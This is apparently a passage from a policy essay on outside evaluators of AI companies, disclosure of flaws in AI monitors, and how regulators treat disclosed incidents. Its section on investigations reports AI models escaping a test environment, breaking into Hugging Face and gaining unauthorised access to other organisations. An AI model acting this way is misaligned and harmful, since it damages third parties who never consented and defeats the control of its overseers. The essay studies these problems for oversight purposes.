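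Cotra argues that this is backwards. Auditors check whether a company has followed an established standard, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If experts do not yet agree on what counts as good evidence, publishing the evidence is how they will come to agree. This argument is strong for evaluations of dangerous behaviour but weaker for a claim that a certain input gets past a filter, because any competent outsider with access can test that claim and report the result in one sentence.

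*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raises a different objection, that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no powers that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, which is evidence that it will contradict the company, though a harsher finding would be a better test. The disagreement did not force Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a government and the bank cannot remove them.

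Funding is a further complication. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support evaluators.

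To judge a disputed flaw, an outside evaluator needs only the monitor, the original records and the right to publish a short verdict without the company's approval. The company should appoint the evaluator before any dispute, because one hired in the middle of a scandal looks like part of the company's defence, and negotiating access takes time. OpenAI already has part of this in place. METR recently helped it stress-test a monitor, and the two have a preliminary agreement for another assessment.

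### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Someone who finds a security flaw in ordinary software can report it privately to the maker and agree on when to publish it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero normally gives makers 90 days to release a repair. The threat of publication gives makers a reason to act. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) estimated that software companies were about two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment once a flaw was public.

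Delaying disclosure of a flaw until it is repaired also protects an oversight tool against overreaction. If managers learn of the flaw and its repair on the same day, a critic has a weaker case for dropping the tool. An attacker who wants to discredit the tool will ignore this procedure. But an institution should not treat everyone who publishes early as an attacker, because some will have reported the flaw privately and received no reply.

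This system is poorly suited to AI flaws. The same input may fool several companies' models, so a report to one company leaves the others exposed. A developer may be able to make a bad behaviour rarer but not remove it, so there is no obvious date when the flaw is fixed. Many companies' terms of use also forbid the testing that would reveal such flaws, and a researcher who violates those terms can lose access or face a lawsuit.

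In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a scheme to address these problems. Researchers would submit a standard report that describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and which systems it affects. Developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not only security ones, and would promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose system might share the flaw. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities with one another, but that arrangement gives outside researchers no way to take part.

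A report on an oversight tool should also estimate how often the flaw matters in normal use. Curl's experience with Anthropic's scanning service showed that a report can identify a real fault but misstate its importance. Outsiders cannot always make that estimate without the company's data, so the company should publish its own alongside theirs.

### When disclosure brings an investigation

Companies will look less hard for flaws if they expect to suffer for finding them. A European case has raised this problem in practice. During security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents.

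The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Euronews' reporting, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that report, saying the cases could open in December or slip into January, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human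 direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

The case for investigating is strong. The agents broke into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. A regulator that accepted each company's own account would learn only what the company chose to tell it. If disclosure guaranteed immunity, a company could take large risks and escape the consequences by publishing a blog post. An investigation is not a penalty, and it could clear both companies.

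Fining a company that discloses a compromise may discourage the next company from disclosing one. Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of discovering an incident that a company conceals, and would then fine it 3% of turnover. Concealment costs the company 0.6% of turnover on average, so disclosure is cheaper only if the fine for a disclosed incident is lower than that. If both fines are 3%, the company does better financially to stay silent. The regulator can make disclosure cheaper than concealment by fining disclosed incidents less or by getting better at finding hidden ones. The chance of discovering a break-in may be well above 20%, because the victim may notice it and complain. A monitor that fails silently has no such victim, so companies are most tempted to conceal this kind of incident.

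American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 by letting pilots and air traffic controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty, though it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The regulator first tried to run the scheme itself, but brought in NASA because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the body that could punish them.

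In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new legal claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that period, so the programme may not have caused the whole decline.

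Legal protection for apologies seems to achieve less on its own. Many American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues (2019) found that these laws did not reduce doctors' risk of being sued, and that doctors who did not perform surgery faced more lawsuits after the laws took effect. An apology may have alerted some patients to an error they would otherwise have missed. The Michigan hospitals had offered an investigation and money as well as an apology.

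An AI regulator could adapt the aviation rule. It could waive or reduce fines for flaws in monitors and evaluations that a company reports within days, if the company also keeps its records, lets an outsider check them and repairs the tool by an agreed date. Break-ins like those in July would fall outside the waiver, as accidents do in aviation, but prompt disclosure could still reduce the fine.
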